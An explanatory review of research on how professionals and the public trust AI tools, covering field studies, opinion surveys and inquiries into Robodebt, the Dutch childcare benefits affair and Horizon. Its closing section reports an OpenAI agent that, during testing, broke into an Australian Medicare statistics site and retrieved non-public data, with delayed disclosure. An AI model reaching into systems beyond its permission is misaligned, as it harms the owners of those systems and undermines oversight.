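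Full automation raised the eventual hiring rate by 11 percentage points, or 73 per cent, which implies an increase from about 15 to 26 per cent. Assessors who saw GPT-4's scores did no better than those working alone. They largely disregarded the scores because they thought the AI could not recognise the signs of a good teacher.

This is strong evidence of under-reliance, but the design may have contributed to it. Assessors had to commit to a score before they saw the AI's, as did the dermatologists who seldom changed their ratings of skin lesions. In VoxDev's *How should development economists think about the future of AI?* (2025), Yanagizawa-Drott describes the organisation's reviewers as often overburdened, so some may also have had little time to reconsider a score.

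The study also measured success only by whom the organisation's own interviewers hired, not by how well those people later taught. GPT-4 may have been better at predicting whom the interviewers would like than at finding good teachers. But the assessors had the same task, so the result still shows that their objections to the AI's scores did not improve selection.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), whose work Angelova and colleagues review, also found that managers who often overrode a hiring test's recommendations hired worse employees. Irlenbusch describes hiring research in which managers used their authority to pursue their own aims, which reduced the benefit of accurate predictions.

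*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) found that people and AI together did better than either alone at finding job candidates. The study covered 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, for which the company's recruiters searched a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could first look through a list of candidates that an algorithm recommended, or skip it and search for themselves. The candidates' names, photographs and gender were hidden.

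Kaya and Bogers measured fairness by whether qualified women and men had similar chances of selection. For example, if recruiters contacted 8 per cent of qualified women and 10 per cent of qualified men, the ratio of the two rates would be 0.8. By this measure, recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the algorithm did. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the algorithm's recommendations and then kept searching.

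This may reflect a better division of labour than in Ghana. The Danish recruiters could keep a few of the algorithm's suggestions and add people it had missed, whereas the assessors in Ghana had to decide whether to replace their own score. But the Danish recruiters also chose when to look at the recommendations. If they looked more often in industries with balanced groups of candidates, the lists would look fairer even if the algorithm had no effect. The study also measured fairness between women and men, not accuracy, and Jobindex does not know whom employers hired.

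Recruiters may rely on AI even when they do not follow its recommendations. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals, who believed that they had the final say. But generative AI had shaped much of the information they used, starting with how they defined the job. Override rates do not capture this kind of reliance, because a recruiter who rejects every AI recommendation may still be choosing from candidates who matched a job description that AI wrote. The interviews cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that researchers should study earlier stages of hiring, not only the final choice. NYU's *Hiring Is Now AI Vs. AI* also reports that the efficiency gains were marginal and that recruiters were losing skills.

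### Doctors in routine practice

Medicine has the strongest field evidence that AI can improve results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with about 106,000 Swedish women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI estimated the risk of cancer, marked suspicious areas and helped determine whether one or two radiologists read the images.

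Radiologists using AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. The selective-outcomes problem is less severe here than in court because doctors learn about many missed cancers when symptoms appear before the next screening. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, although the difference was not statistically significant.

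For every 100 cancers that appeared between screenings in the group without AI, radiologists had found about 282 at screening. On the same scale, about 88 appeared between screenings in the group with AI, and radiologists had found about 363 at screening. Radiologists with AI therefore found about 81 more cancers, but only about 12 fewer appeared before the next screening. Some of the remaining extra cancers might have appeared later, and some might never have caused harm.

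The trial tested AI-supported screening as a whole, so it does not show how often radiologists followed the AI when it was wrong. They could have over-relied on it and still found more cancers. Suppose the AI marks 90 of 100 cancers. Without its help, radiologists find 75 per cent of those 90 and 65 per cent of the other ten, an average of 74 cancers. With its help, they find 85 per cent of the 90 but only 40 per cent of the other ten, an average of 80.5. Experiments with planted errors concentrate on cases like the ten unmarked cancers, but a screening programme has to consider all 100.

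*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied two outpatient clinics in Nigeria, where health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. The health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and said they were highly satisfied with the advice, but neither result shows whether the patients were better off. To judge the plans, physicians at the clinics examined the same patients without knowing which plans had used AI, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. Independent examinations like these are expensive, but they let researchers evaluate the tool without relying on its users' opinions.

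A tool can also change how well people work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Doctors who are used to having suspicious areas highlighted may search less carefully without the tool.

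However, the patients before and after may have differed. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than without AI in the earlier period. Unless the AI made them worse while they were using it, something besides AI probably contributed to the decline. The study is a reason to monitor doctors' unaided skills but does not prove that AI has damaged them.

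### Why people defer in the laboratory and override at work

In the laboratory, nurses accepted half of an AI's wrong recommendations, and radiologists made more mistakes when an AI's suggestions were wrong. In several of the field studies, the problem was instead that people did not follow the tools. Judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, assessors in Ghana disregarded scores that would have improved their choices, and hotline workers refused about a third of the investigations that the system marked as mandatory.

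Part of the contrast between experiments and field studies comes from what researchers can measure. An experimenter who plants many errors in a tool's advice gives participants many chances to over-rely on it. In a court, nobody knows which recommendations were wrong, and researchers usually do not record what the judge would have decided alone.

Professionals at work also have established habits, information from outside the tool and reasons to fear particular mistakes. Laboratory experiments can remove these influences to isolate the effect of an explanation or a confidence score, but the same feature may have little effect on judges who are worried about an election. Field results may not apply to newer tools either, because the Kentucky and mid-Atlantic tools were simple scoring systems from before 2020, and people may respond differently to a chatbot that generates arguments for its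 recommendations.

Laboratory and field evidence agree more closely on how well people judge when to follow a tool. In the laboratory, people often switched to wrong advice almost as readily as to right advice, and most of the mid-Atlantic judges chose their overrides no better than chance. Some judges did beat the algorithm, so an average can hide a few people with useful knowledge.

The hotline workers are the best example of professionals resisting a faulty tool, but they had learned to assess families without it. Their successors may never have had that practice. An organisation could give staff regular practice by withholding the tool in a random sample of cases where doing so is safe, and could use the same cases to check whether unaided decisions were getting worse.

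## Surveys of public trust in AI

Unlike judges, recruiters and doctors, most members of the public cannot see what a decision tool recommends, so surveys ask them about AI in general, particular uses of it, or the companies that build it and the governments that regulate it. Polls often report the answers to all these questions as "trust in AI", although they differ considerably.

### Trust in what, and in whom

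The largest study is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and funded by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the researchers surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries. They randomly assigned each person to answer about AI in general, generative AI, AI in healthcare or AI in human resources. The question was "How willing are you to trust" that kind of AI, with seven answers from completely unwilling to completely willing.

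More recent polls cover the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, which asked 5,119 adults about companies and the government. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) draws on a June survey of 3,488 adults, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) draws on a May survey of 3,270. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) collects polls by several organisations, mostly from 2025.

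| Trust in | What the question asked about | Where and when | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Willingness to trust AI systems | 47 countries, 2024–25 | 45% willing | Gillespie and colleagues |
| A particular use | Willingness to trust AI in healthcare | 47 countries, 2024–25 | 52% willing | Gillespie and colleagues |
| A particular use | Willingness to trust AI in human resources | 47 countries, 2024–25 | 42% willing | Gillespie and colleagues |
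| A particular use | Comfort with AI in one's own diagnosis and treatment | US, June 2026 | 30% comfortable, 60% uncomfortable | Yam and colleagues |
| Companies | Trust that companies using AI will protect personal data | 30 countries, 2025 | 48% agree | Stanford HAI |
| Companies | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | US, May 2026 | 27% "a lot" or "some" | Gallup |
| Companies | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | US, February 2026 | 59% little or none | Gottfried and colleagues |
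| Government | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | US, February 2026 | 67% little or none | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Government | Trust in one's own government to regulate AI responsibly | International | 54% on average, 31% in the US | Stanford HAI |

Because respondents were randomly assigned, the ten-point gap between healthcare and human resources is unlikely to be due to differences in who answered. But the descriptions may have contributed to the gap. Before answering, respondents read that healthcare AI is "used to improve the diagnosis of disease", which suggests that it works. Americans were less favourable when Yam and colleagues asked them about AI in their own care.

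People's answers also depend on whether a human checks the result. Yam and colleagues found that 78 per cent of Americans were open to AI translating for patients, but only 26 per cent would let it do so without a final human review. For decisions on insurance claims, 46 per cent wanted AI to play no part and 5 per cent would let it decide alone.

Gottfried and colleagues asked the same people about companies and the government, so the eight-point difference between the two is easier to interpret than differences between polls. But confidence in the government depends partly on who is in power. Between the 2024 and 2026 surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 per cent, while among Republicans it fell from 70 to 61. Because these changes partly offset each other,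 the overall share rose only from 62 to 67 per cent.

People who doubt that the government will regulate AI well may still want it to try. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66 per cent wanted more regulation and 12 per cent wanted less. Respondents most trusted independent experts outside government and the AI industry to regulate AI. This fits the argument that public trust in AI depends on the authorities that inspect it.

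Surveys also differ in whether they ask about companies or their leaders. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asks about the people who run major AI companies, while Gallup and Pew ask how businesses will behave. Someone could distrust a chief executive and still expect the law to make the company behave acceptably.

### Wording and the middle answer

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of American adults. Three of them show how much the results depend on which answers respondents can choose from.

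| Survey | Negative | Middle | Positive | Negative answers per positive one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | 52% more concerned than excited | 37% | 9% more excited than concerned | 5.8 |
| Gallup, May 2026 | 39% more harm than good | 52% | 9% more good than harm | 4.3 |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 55% more harm | Not offered | 34% more good | 1.6 |

Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked whether AI does more harm or good, but only one offered a middle answer. In the survey without it, the negative share was 16 points higher and the positive share 25 points higher. People who choose the middle answer may lean slightly positive when they have to pick a side. However, Gallup surveyed people online and Quinnipiac by telephone, about two months apart, which could also have affected the results. To isolate the effect of the middle answer, a pollster would have to randomly assign people to a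 version with or without it.

Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, however the questions were worded, but the wording affected the size of the majority. A headline could report almost six worried Americans for every enthusiast using Pew's figures, but fewer than two using Quinnipiac's.

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, found that excitement and nervousness were almost equally common, and often present in the same people. A middle answer in a survey may therefore reflect mixed feelings rather than indecision.

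Survey results also depend on how researchers count neutral answers. Across the four subjects in the Melbourne study, 46 per cent of people were willing to trust AI, 35 per cent were unwilling and 19 per cent were neither. Gillespie and colleagues combine the last two groups to report that over half are "wary", but it would be equally accurate to report that more people are willing to trust AI than unwilling.

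The questions Roser compares measure hopes and fears about AI's effects, not trust itself. A loan officer may trust a lending model's forecasts and still believe that AI does society more harm than good. Gillespie and colleagues found a similar split, with 65 per cent of people saying AI systems could provide accurate output and a helpful service, but only 52 per cent considering them safe and ethically sound.

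Roser included only surveys that recruit people at random, because polls that anyone can join may give badly wrong results. One such poll found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question and found that 3 per cent agreed.

Even good panels miss most of the people they try to reach. In Pew's October 2026 survey, which Park (2026) describes in *Methodology*, 88 per cent of the panel members contacted took part, but the response rate was 3 per cent after counting everyone who had refused to join the panel or had left it. The margin of error of 1.5 percentage points covers only chance variation in who was sampled, not the possibility that people who refuse surveys also think differently about AI.

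### Why countries differ

Everett and colleagues describe a review of more than 500 studies in 62 countries, in which average trust in AI ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. In the Melbourne study, the share of people willing to trust AI ranged from 25 per cent in Finland to 79 per cent in Nigeria. This share averaged 57 per cent in emerging economies and 39 per cent in advanced ones.

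Spain comes last in the review but is among the four most trusting advanced economies in the Melbourne study. One reason may be that the review combines studies of different systems. If researchers in one country mostly study navigation software and those in another mostly study self-driving cars, the two countries' averages will differ even if their populations have identical views.

Everett and colleagues suggest confidence in government as one possible explanation for the real differences. People who expect the state to control AI have less to fear from it. Stanford HAI reports that 81 per cent of people in Singapore and 76 per cent in Indonesia trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31 per cent in the United States. But only a little over half of Singaporeans in the Melbourne study were willing to trust AI itself. A general readiness to trust may also contribute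 to the link, since it would raise trust in both government and AI.

People may trust a foreign regulator less than their own. Pew Research Center surveyed people in 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), and most trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Across these countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to do so, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China.

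Experience with the technology may also help explain why trust in AI is higher in emerging economies. In the Melbourne study, 80 per cent of people in emerging economies used AI at least every few months, compared with 58 per cent in advanced ones. People in emerging economies were also more likely to have had some training. But Hungarians were about as willing to trust AI as Singaporeans, even though they used it much less. It is also unclear whether using AI leads people to trust it, because people who already trust it have more reason to try it.

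Trends within the United States fit this explanation poorly. Gallup found that the share of Americans who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 to 70 per cent in two years, while attitudes towards AI became less positive. Young adults use chatbots more than older people do, yet the share of those aged 18 to 29 who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 per cent in one year. As people use a system, they may learn about its faults as well as its uses.

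Part of the gap between richer and poorer countries probably comes from who answers online surveys. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian respondents in the Melbourne study were more urban and better educated than the population. In India, 92 per cent of the study's respondents reported using AI at least every few months, while only 14 per cent of Indian adults in Pew Research Center's international survey had heard a lot about AI. The questions differ, but the two samples are unlikely to represent the same public.

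Stanford HAI also cites whole-population data showing higher AI adoption in richer countries, the reverse of the Melbourne pattern. Gillespie and colleagues found that differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education, but that adjustment cannot correct for every difference between Nigerians who join online panels and those who don't.

### Whether the same answer means the same thing

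Response style is a habit of answering survey questions in a certain way, whatever the subject. Some people agree with most statements, and others avoid the ends of a scale. If these habits are more common in some countries than in others, the resulting differences in answers can look like differences in trust.

The Melbourne study allows a rough check on whether people in emerging economies simply prefer high answers in surveys. They were more likely than people in advanced economies to feel at least moderately optimistic about AI (82 against 61 per cent) and excited (74 against 51), but less likely to feel worried (56 against 64). If they simply preferred high answers, they should have reported more worry too. That habit therefore cannot explain the whole difference, although a habit of speaking well of new technology still could.

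Measurement invariance means that a question measures the same thing, on the same scale, in each country. A simple model of an answer shows what this requires:

answer = starting point + (sensitivity × trust) + chance variation

Suppose that people in two countries have the same average trust in AI, 5 on a hidden scale from 0 to 10, and that sensitivity is 0.6 in both. The starting point is 1 in the first country and 2 in the second, perhaps because the translated question sounds warmer there. The average answers are then 1 + (0.6 × 5) = 4 and 2 + (0.6 × 5) = 5. On the Melbourne study's seven-point scale, 4 means "neither willing nor unwilling" and 5 means "somewhat willing". If everyone had exactly average trust and answers did not vary by chance, a poll would show that nobody in the first country trusts AI and everybody in the second does.

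When only the starting points differ, researchers can still study patterns within each country, such as whether trust rises with education. Comparing national averages requires the same starting point and the same sensitivity in every country.

If a survey asks several questions about trust, researchers can test whether each one works the same way in different countries. A question probably works differently in one country if people there give it unusually high answers compared with people elsewhere who answer the other questions the same way. The test can miss a habit that raises every answer equally, because that looks like greater trust. Asking everyone to rate the same imaginary system, with a stated error rate, would help reveal such a habit.

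Gillespie and colleagues had translators put each questionnaire into the local language and different translators turn it back into English. This catches mistranslations but not differences in how people use a rating scale. Everett and colleagues warn that cross-cultural results may reflect response styles, biased samples or questions that measure different things in different cultures. The gap between 47 and 80 is therefore weak evidence that Malaysians would trust a given system more than Spaniards would.

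### Rising use and low trust

Americans use AI more each year, but their opinion of it is worsening. Gottfried and colleagues report that 49 per cent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 per cent in 2024, although Pew changed the question between surveys. In Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*, 24 per cent say they use AI tools "often", up from 17 per cent the previous autumn. Gallup found that the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 per cent over the past year.

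These trends need not involve the same people. If 49 per cent of adults use chatbots and 59 per cent have little or no confidence in AI companies, at least 8 per cent of adults must belong to both groups. The true overlap is probably larger, but measuring it requires individual respondents' answers.

In the Melbourne survey, 66 per cent of people used AI at least every few months but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it, so at least 20 per cent used it without being willing to trust it. We can't conclude the same about weekly users, because only 38 per cent of people used AI every week and all of them could be among the 46 per cent who were willing to trust it. People who trusted AI more also tended to use it more, with a correlation of 0.48.

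People can reasonably use AI they do not fully trust. Searching for information is the most common use of chatbots in Pew's survey, and users can check many of the results. People may also find AI useful themselves and still expect it to harm society. Among all American adults, 28 per cent said that chatbots help keep them informed and 5 per cent said that they do the opposite. But 40 per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16 per cent expected a positive one.

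People have little choice about some of their AI use. Sixty per cent of Americans read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. In the Melbourne study, 90 per cent of people used social media, and almost half of all respondents did not know that it relies on AI. At work, half of employees feared being left behind if they did not use AI, and two-thirds said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Like the people who follow advice from chatbots they rate poorly, these employees may rely on AI more than their stated trust suggests.

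### Why surveys cannot show calibration

An opinion survey measures how much people trust AI, not how trustworthy it is. If 40 per cent of people in one country and 70 per cent in another trust AI to diagnose cancer, nobody can tell which public's trust is better calibrated without testing the systems their hospitals use. Gallup's falling figure could mean that Americans are becoming unfairly suspicious of businesses, or that they are noticing real misconduct.

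Answers to questions about AI in general are even harder to check against performance, because "AI" has no single error rate. One respondent may be thinking of a chatbot and another of a credit score. Someone who trusts every system a little might answer "somewhat willing", and so might someone who trusts good systems and rejects bad ones, although only the second person's trust is well calibrated.

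Expert opinion cannot establish whether the public trusts AI too little. Stanford HAI reports a 2024 survey in which 84 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44 per cent of the American public. Both groups were making predictions, and people who chose to work on AI may be optimistic for reasons other than evidence.

A survey could better measure whether people's trust matches a system's accuracy by asking them how often the system is right and comparing their estimates with its test results, much as Steyvers and colleagues did with answers from language models. If applicants thought a bank's lending model was right 70 per cent of the time and tests showed it was right 90 per cent of the time, they would be underrating it. The survey would still have to ask about different kinds of applicant to find out whether people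 know where the model fails. Companies and regulators have no comparable accuracy score, so a survey of trust in them would need to be compared with their record, including how quickly they found and corrected harmful mistakes.

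## Public inquiries into failures of automated systems

Public inquiries, unlike opinion surveys, can establish how quickly an institution found and corrected its mistakes. Inquiry members read internal emails and question officials under oath, so they can work out who knew about a fault and when. In three of the best-documented scandals, public bodies demanded money that many people did not owe. Only the Dutch scandal involved machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past cases.

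| | Robodebt, Australia | Childcare benefits affair, Netherlands | Horizon, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of software | Data matching and arithmetic | Machine-learning risk model, alongside investigations started by people | Accounting software |
| What it computed | A debt, from annual income spread evenly over the year | The risk that a benefit claim contained mistakes | The cash and stock a branch should have |
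| Who relied on it | Welfare department | Tax officials | Post Office investigators, prosecutors and courts |
| People affected | More than 400,000 charged with debts | An early estimate of 26,000 parents | About 1,000 convicted |

### Robodebt

Robodebt was meant to recover overpaid benefits going back to the financial year 2010–11. Australian benefits depend on what people earn each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed what employers had paid them over a longer period, often a whole year. When the two sets of records did not match, the Department of Human Services asked people to explain the difference. If they did not supply payslips or other proof, the system spread their annual pay evenly over 26 fortnights, a method called income averaging.

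Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and lived on benefits for the rest. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$550 | 550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$125 |
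| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,150 | A$1,625 |
| Benefit paid | A$7,150 | A$7,150 |
| Apparent debt | A$0 | A$5,525 |

This person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Such errors do not cancel out across the population, because people mostly claim benefits when they are earning least. Their average income over the year is usually higher than their income while on benefits, and averaging creates a debt from the difference. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students, whose academic year does not match the tax year, are especially unlikely to have stable earnings.

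Government lawyers advised before the scheme began that averaging did not comply with the law. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Whiteford says he gave a warning in 2017 and thought at the time that officials could not possibly have made such a mistake.

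Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the first level of Australia's administrative appeals tribunal also rejected averaging in numerous cases. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, and the department did not appeal against them. Each ruling helped one person, and the department kept using the same calculation for everyone else.

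Contesting a Robodebt debt was hard because people had to find payslips that might be six years old, or persuade a former employer to supply the figures. Before Robodebt, staff had made many of these enquiries themselves. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, this was abuse of automation more than automation bias, because the department had removed much of the human checking that might have exposed the error.

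The scheme ended only after a challenge in the Federal Court. Deanna Amato, a former student, sued after the government took her tax refund to repay an alleged debt, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was invalid. By then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts, or roughly A$4,000 per person, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

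The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which the government set up in August 2022, found that averaging as the department used it was neither accurate nor lawful. In the preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, said she had expected to find out how a "patently unreliable methodology" became policy but was startled by how many other things had gone wrong. Officials had shown little interest in whether the scheme was legal and had gone to great lengths to satisfy ministers who wanted savings. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) notes that Holmes also criticised the offices of the information commissioner and the Ombudsman. Mothers told the commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

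The government agreed in 2020 to refund what it had collected and to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents can claim back part of what they pay for childcare from the tax authority. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines a model that the authority introduced in 2013 to score claims by their risk of being inaccurate. The model was self-learning, so it could change how it worked as it processed more cases. According to a post in the AI Incident Database, the model served as a first filter, and officials then examined the claims with the highest scores.

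The model flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch ones. Amnesty International reports that an official had to review each flagged claim by hand without knowing why the model had flagged it. Reviewers therefore could not check the basis for the flag, and the flag alone could make an ordinary claim look suspicious.

A self-learning model can also reinforce its own bias. Suppose 5 per cent of claims in each group contain mistakes, but officials check 400 claims from non-Dutch parents and only 100 from Dutch parents. They will find 20 mistakes among the non-Dutch parents and five among the Dutch parents. If the model learns from these totals without adjusting for the number of checks, it will rate non-Dutch parents as four times as risky and send even more of their claims for checking.

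A mistaken flag could ruin a family because officials and courts often applied the law to make parents repay the whole year's benefit if they could not account for part of their childcare costs. Someone who had received €10,000 and could not prove a payment of €200 might owe all €10,000. Chermaine Leysner, a student with three children under six, received a bill for more than €100,000, according to Against Child Trafficking's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe*, and the affair took up nine years of her life.

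Officials had good evidence of injustice by 2017. That March, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in an internal memo that the authority had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. The authority did not follow her advice. In August, the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families in the same investigation.

The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024) helps explain why such warnings had so little effect. The report, which followed a parliamentary inquiry with 40 public hearings, describes how the government expected fraud control to bring in money, giving agencies an incentive to look for fraud even where none existed. The law also treated small mistakes as fraud. Politicians and journalists had demanded tougher enforcement, and parents who protested could easily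 look like cheats making excuses.

Parents could go to court, but judges did not protect them. The 2024 committee found that the administrative courts knew how devastating the policy was and ignored it. The highest administrative court abandoned its strict reading of the law only in October 2019. An earlier parliamentary report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, described the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The 2024 committee went further, blaming all three branches of government and warning that the patterns behind the scandal remained. The data protection authority also concluded that "very little has changed", according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

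The government has promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognises as a victim. By 2025 it had recognised about 40,000, well above the early estimate. BTW Media points out that official forecasts and completion figures do not prove that each family has received everything it is due.

These totals include harm that machine learning did not cause. Some of the harshest cases began when investigators suspected a childcare agency and stopped payments to all the parents who used it. A more accurate model would have put fewer innocent parents under suspicion, but it would not have changed the repayment rules or made the courts more willing to intervene.

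### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Fujitsu's Horizon software recorded transactions in British post offices from 1999 and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. The self-employed subpostmasters who ran most branches generally had to cover any shortfall themselves. Software faults created shortfalls where no money was missing, and the Post Office treated these as evidence of theft or false accounting. Around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

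A system can be right almost all the time and still produce poor evidence of theft. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts once a week, making 520,000 balances a year. If the software creates a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 balances, it creates 52 a year. If thefts cause another 50, about half of the shortfalls that investigators see are false.

The Post Office had warnings from the start. In a civil case in 2003, an independent expert concluded that Horizon had caused problems at a branch in Lancashire. In 2009, *Computer Weekly* reported on seven subpostmasters with similar complaints. In 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu expert had failed to tell courts about known faults. The Post Office brought few prosecutions based on Horizon data after that, but kept defending the system until it lost a High Court case in December 2019.

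Complaints were easy to discount one at a time. The Post Office told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble, and a subpostmaster who had stolen money would also have blamed the computer. The Post Office investigated and prosecuted many of the cases itself, although it was also the supposed victim. Admitting that Horizon was unreliable would have cast doubt on its accounts and on the convictions it had already won.

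English law made the accusations harder to contest because courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had worked properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, said it considered the rule burdensome and ineffective. From 2000, criminal courts instead applied an older presumption that mechanical devices are in working order.

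The presumption is rebuttable, so a defendant who produces evidence of a fault can make the prosecution prove that the record is reliable. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the fault logs and the detailed transaction data, so a subpostmaster could see that the total was wrong but not show which line of code had caused it. A software fault is also harder to test for than a broken stopwatch, because it may appear only after a rare sequence of events, whereas the stopwatch usually gives the wrong time whoever uses it.

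Civil courts could place a similar burden on subpostmasters. Lee Castleton disputed a shortfall of about £25,000 and represented himself in the High Court in 2007. The judge held that Castleton had to show the accounts were wrong. Castleton lost, and legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

Abolishing the legal presumption that computers work correctly might not have prevented the convictions. In some trials, the Post Office called a Fujitsu witness to say that Horizon worked, and it could have done the same in others. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate the system and disclose its faults. A requirement to prove reliability would help most if defendants could also see the fault records and pay an expert to examine them.

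In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on reforming the presumption. The call did not itself change the law. The ministry has to decide which records a new rule should cover, because prosecutors now use digital material in most cases and could not practically bring an expert to court for every text message.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) heard 298 witnesses over 226 days. The first volume of its final report, published in July 2025, covers redress and the human impact. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims* reports that the inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, was satisfied that Post Office employees, including senior ones, "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of their experiences.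 The chair of the Post Office (2025) apologised the day the volume appeared and admitted that the Post Office "did not listen to postmasters".

Parliament passed a law in 2024 quashing hundreds of convictions from the Post Office Horizon scandal, because appeals would have taken years. Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* puts total redress at more than £1.2 billion for 9,100 people, an average of roughly £130,000 each. The company also set 31 January 2026 as the deadline for new applications to one of the main schemes. Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, recommended that claimants receive what a civil court would award them, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025).

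Deciding who was responsible has taken longer than settling compensation. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that the rest of the report would appear in September 2026 at the earliest, and described even that date as unlikely. The police were waiting for the report before recommending any criminal charges.

### A breach that came to light three months late

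In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. During internal training and testing, OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

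Unlike the systems in the three older scandals, the agent did not make decisions about anyone's benefits. But the public again had to rely on what an organisation chose to disclose about its own system.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
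| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 19 September | Prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Both OpenAI and the government contributed to the delay. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for up to 54 days, until a review of old training and test runs uncovered it. It then took at least 29 days to tell the government. It emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia took about 36 hours to notice the message. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

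The known damage was limited. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said nobody was believed to have accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Albanese also complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

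In the terms of Mayer and colleagues, Australians had reason to doubt OpenAI's ability to control its agents after the breach, and its integrity because of the silence. Doubts about integrity can spread further, in this case to OpenAI's own review, which supplied much of the early evidence that no patient data had leaked. A government that had waited weeks to hear of the breach had less reason to accept that assurance without checking it.

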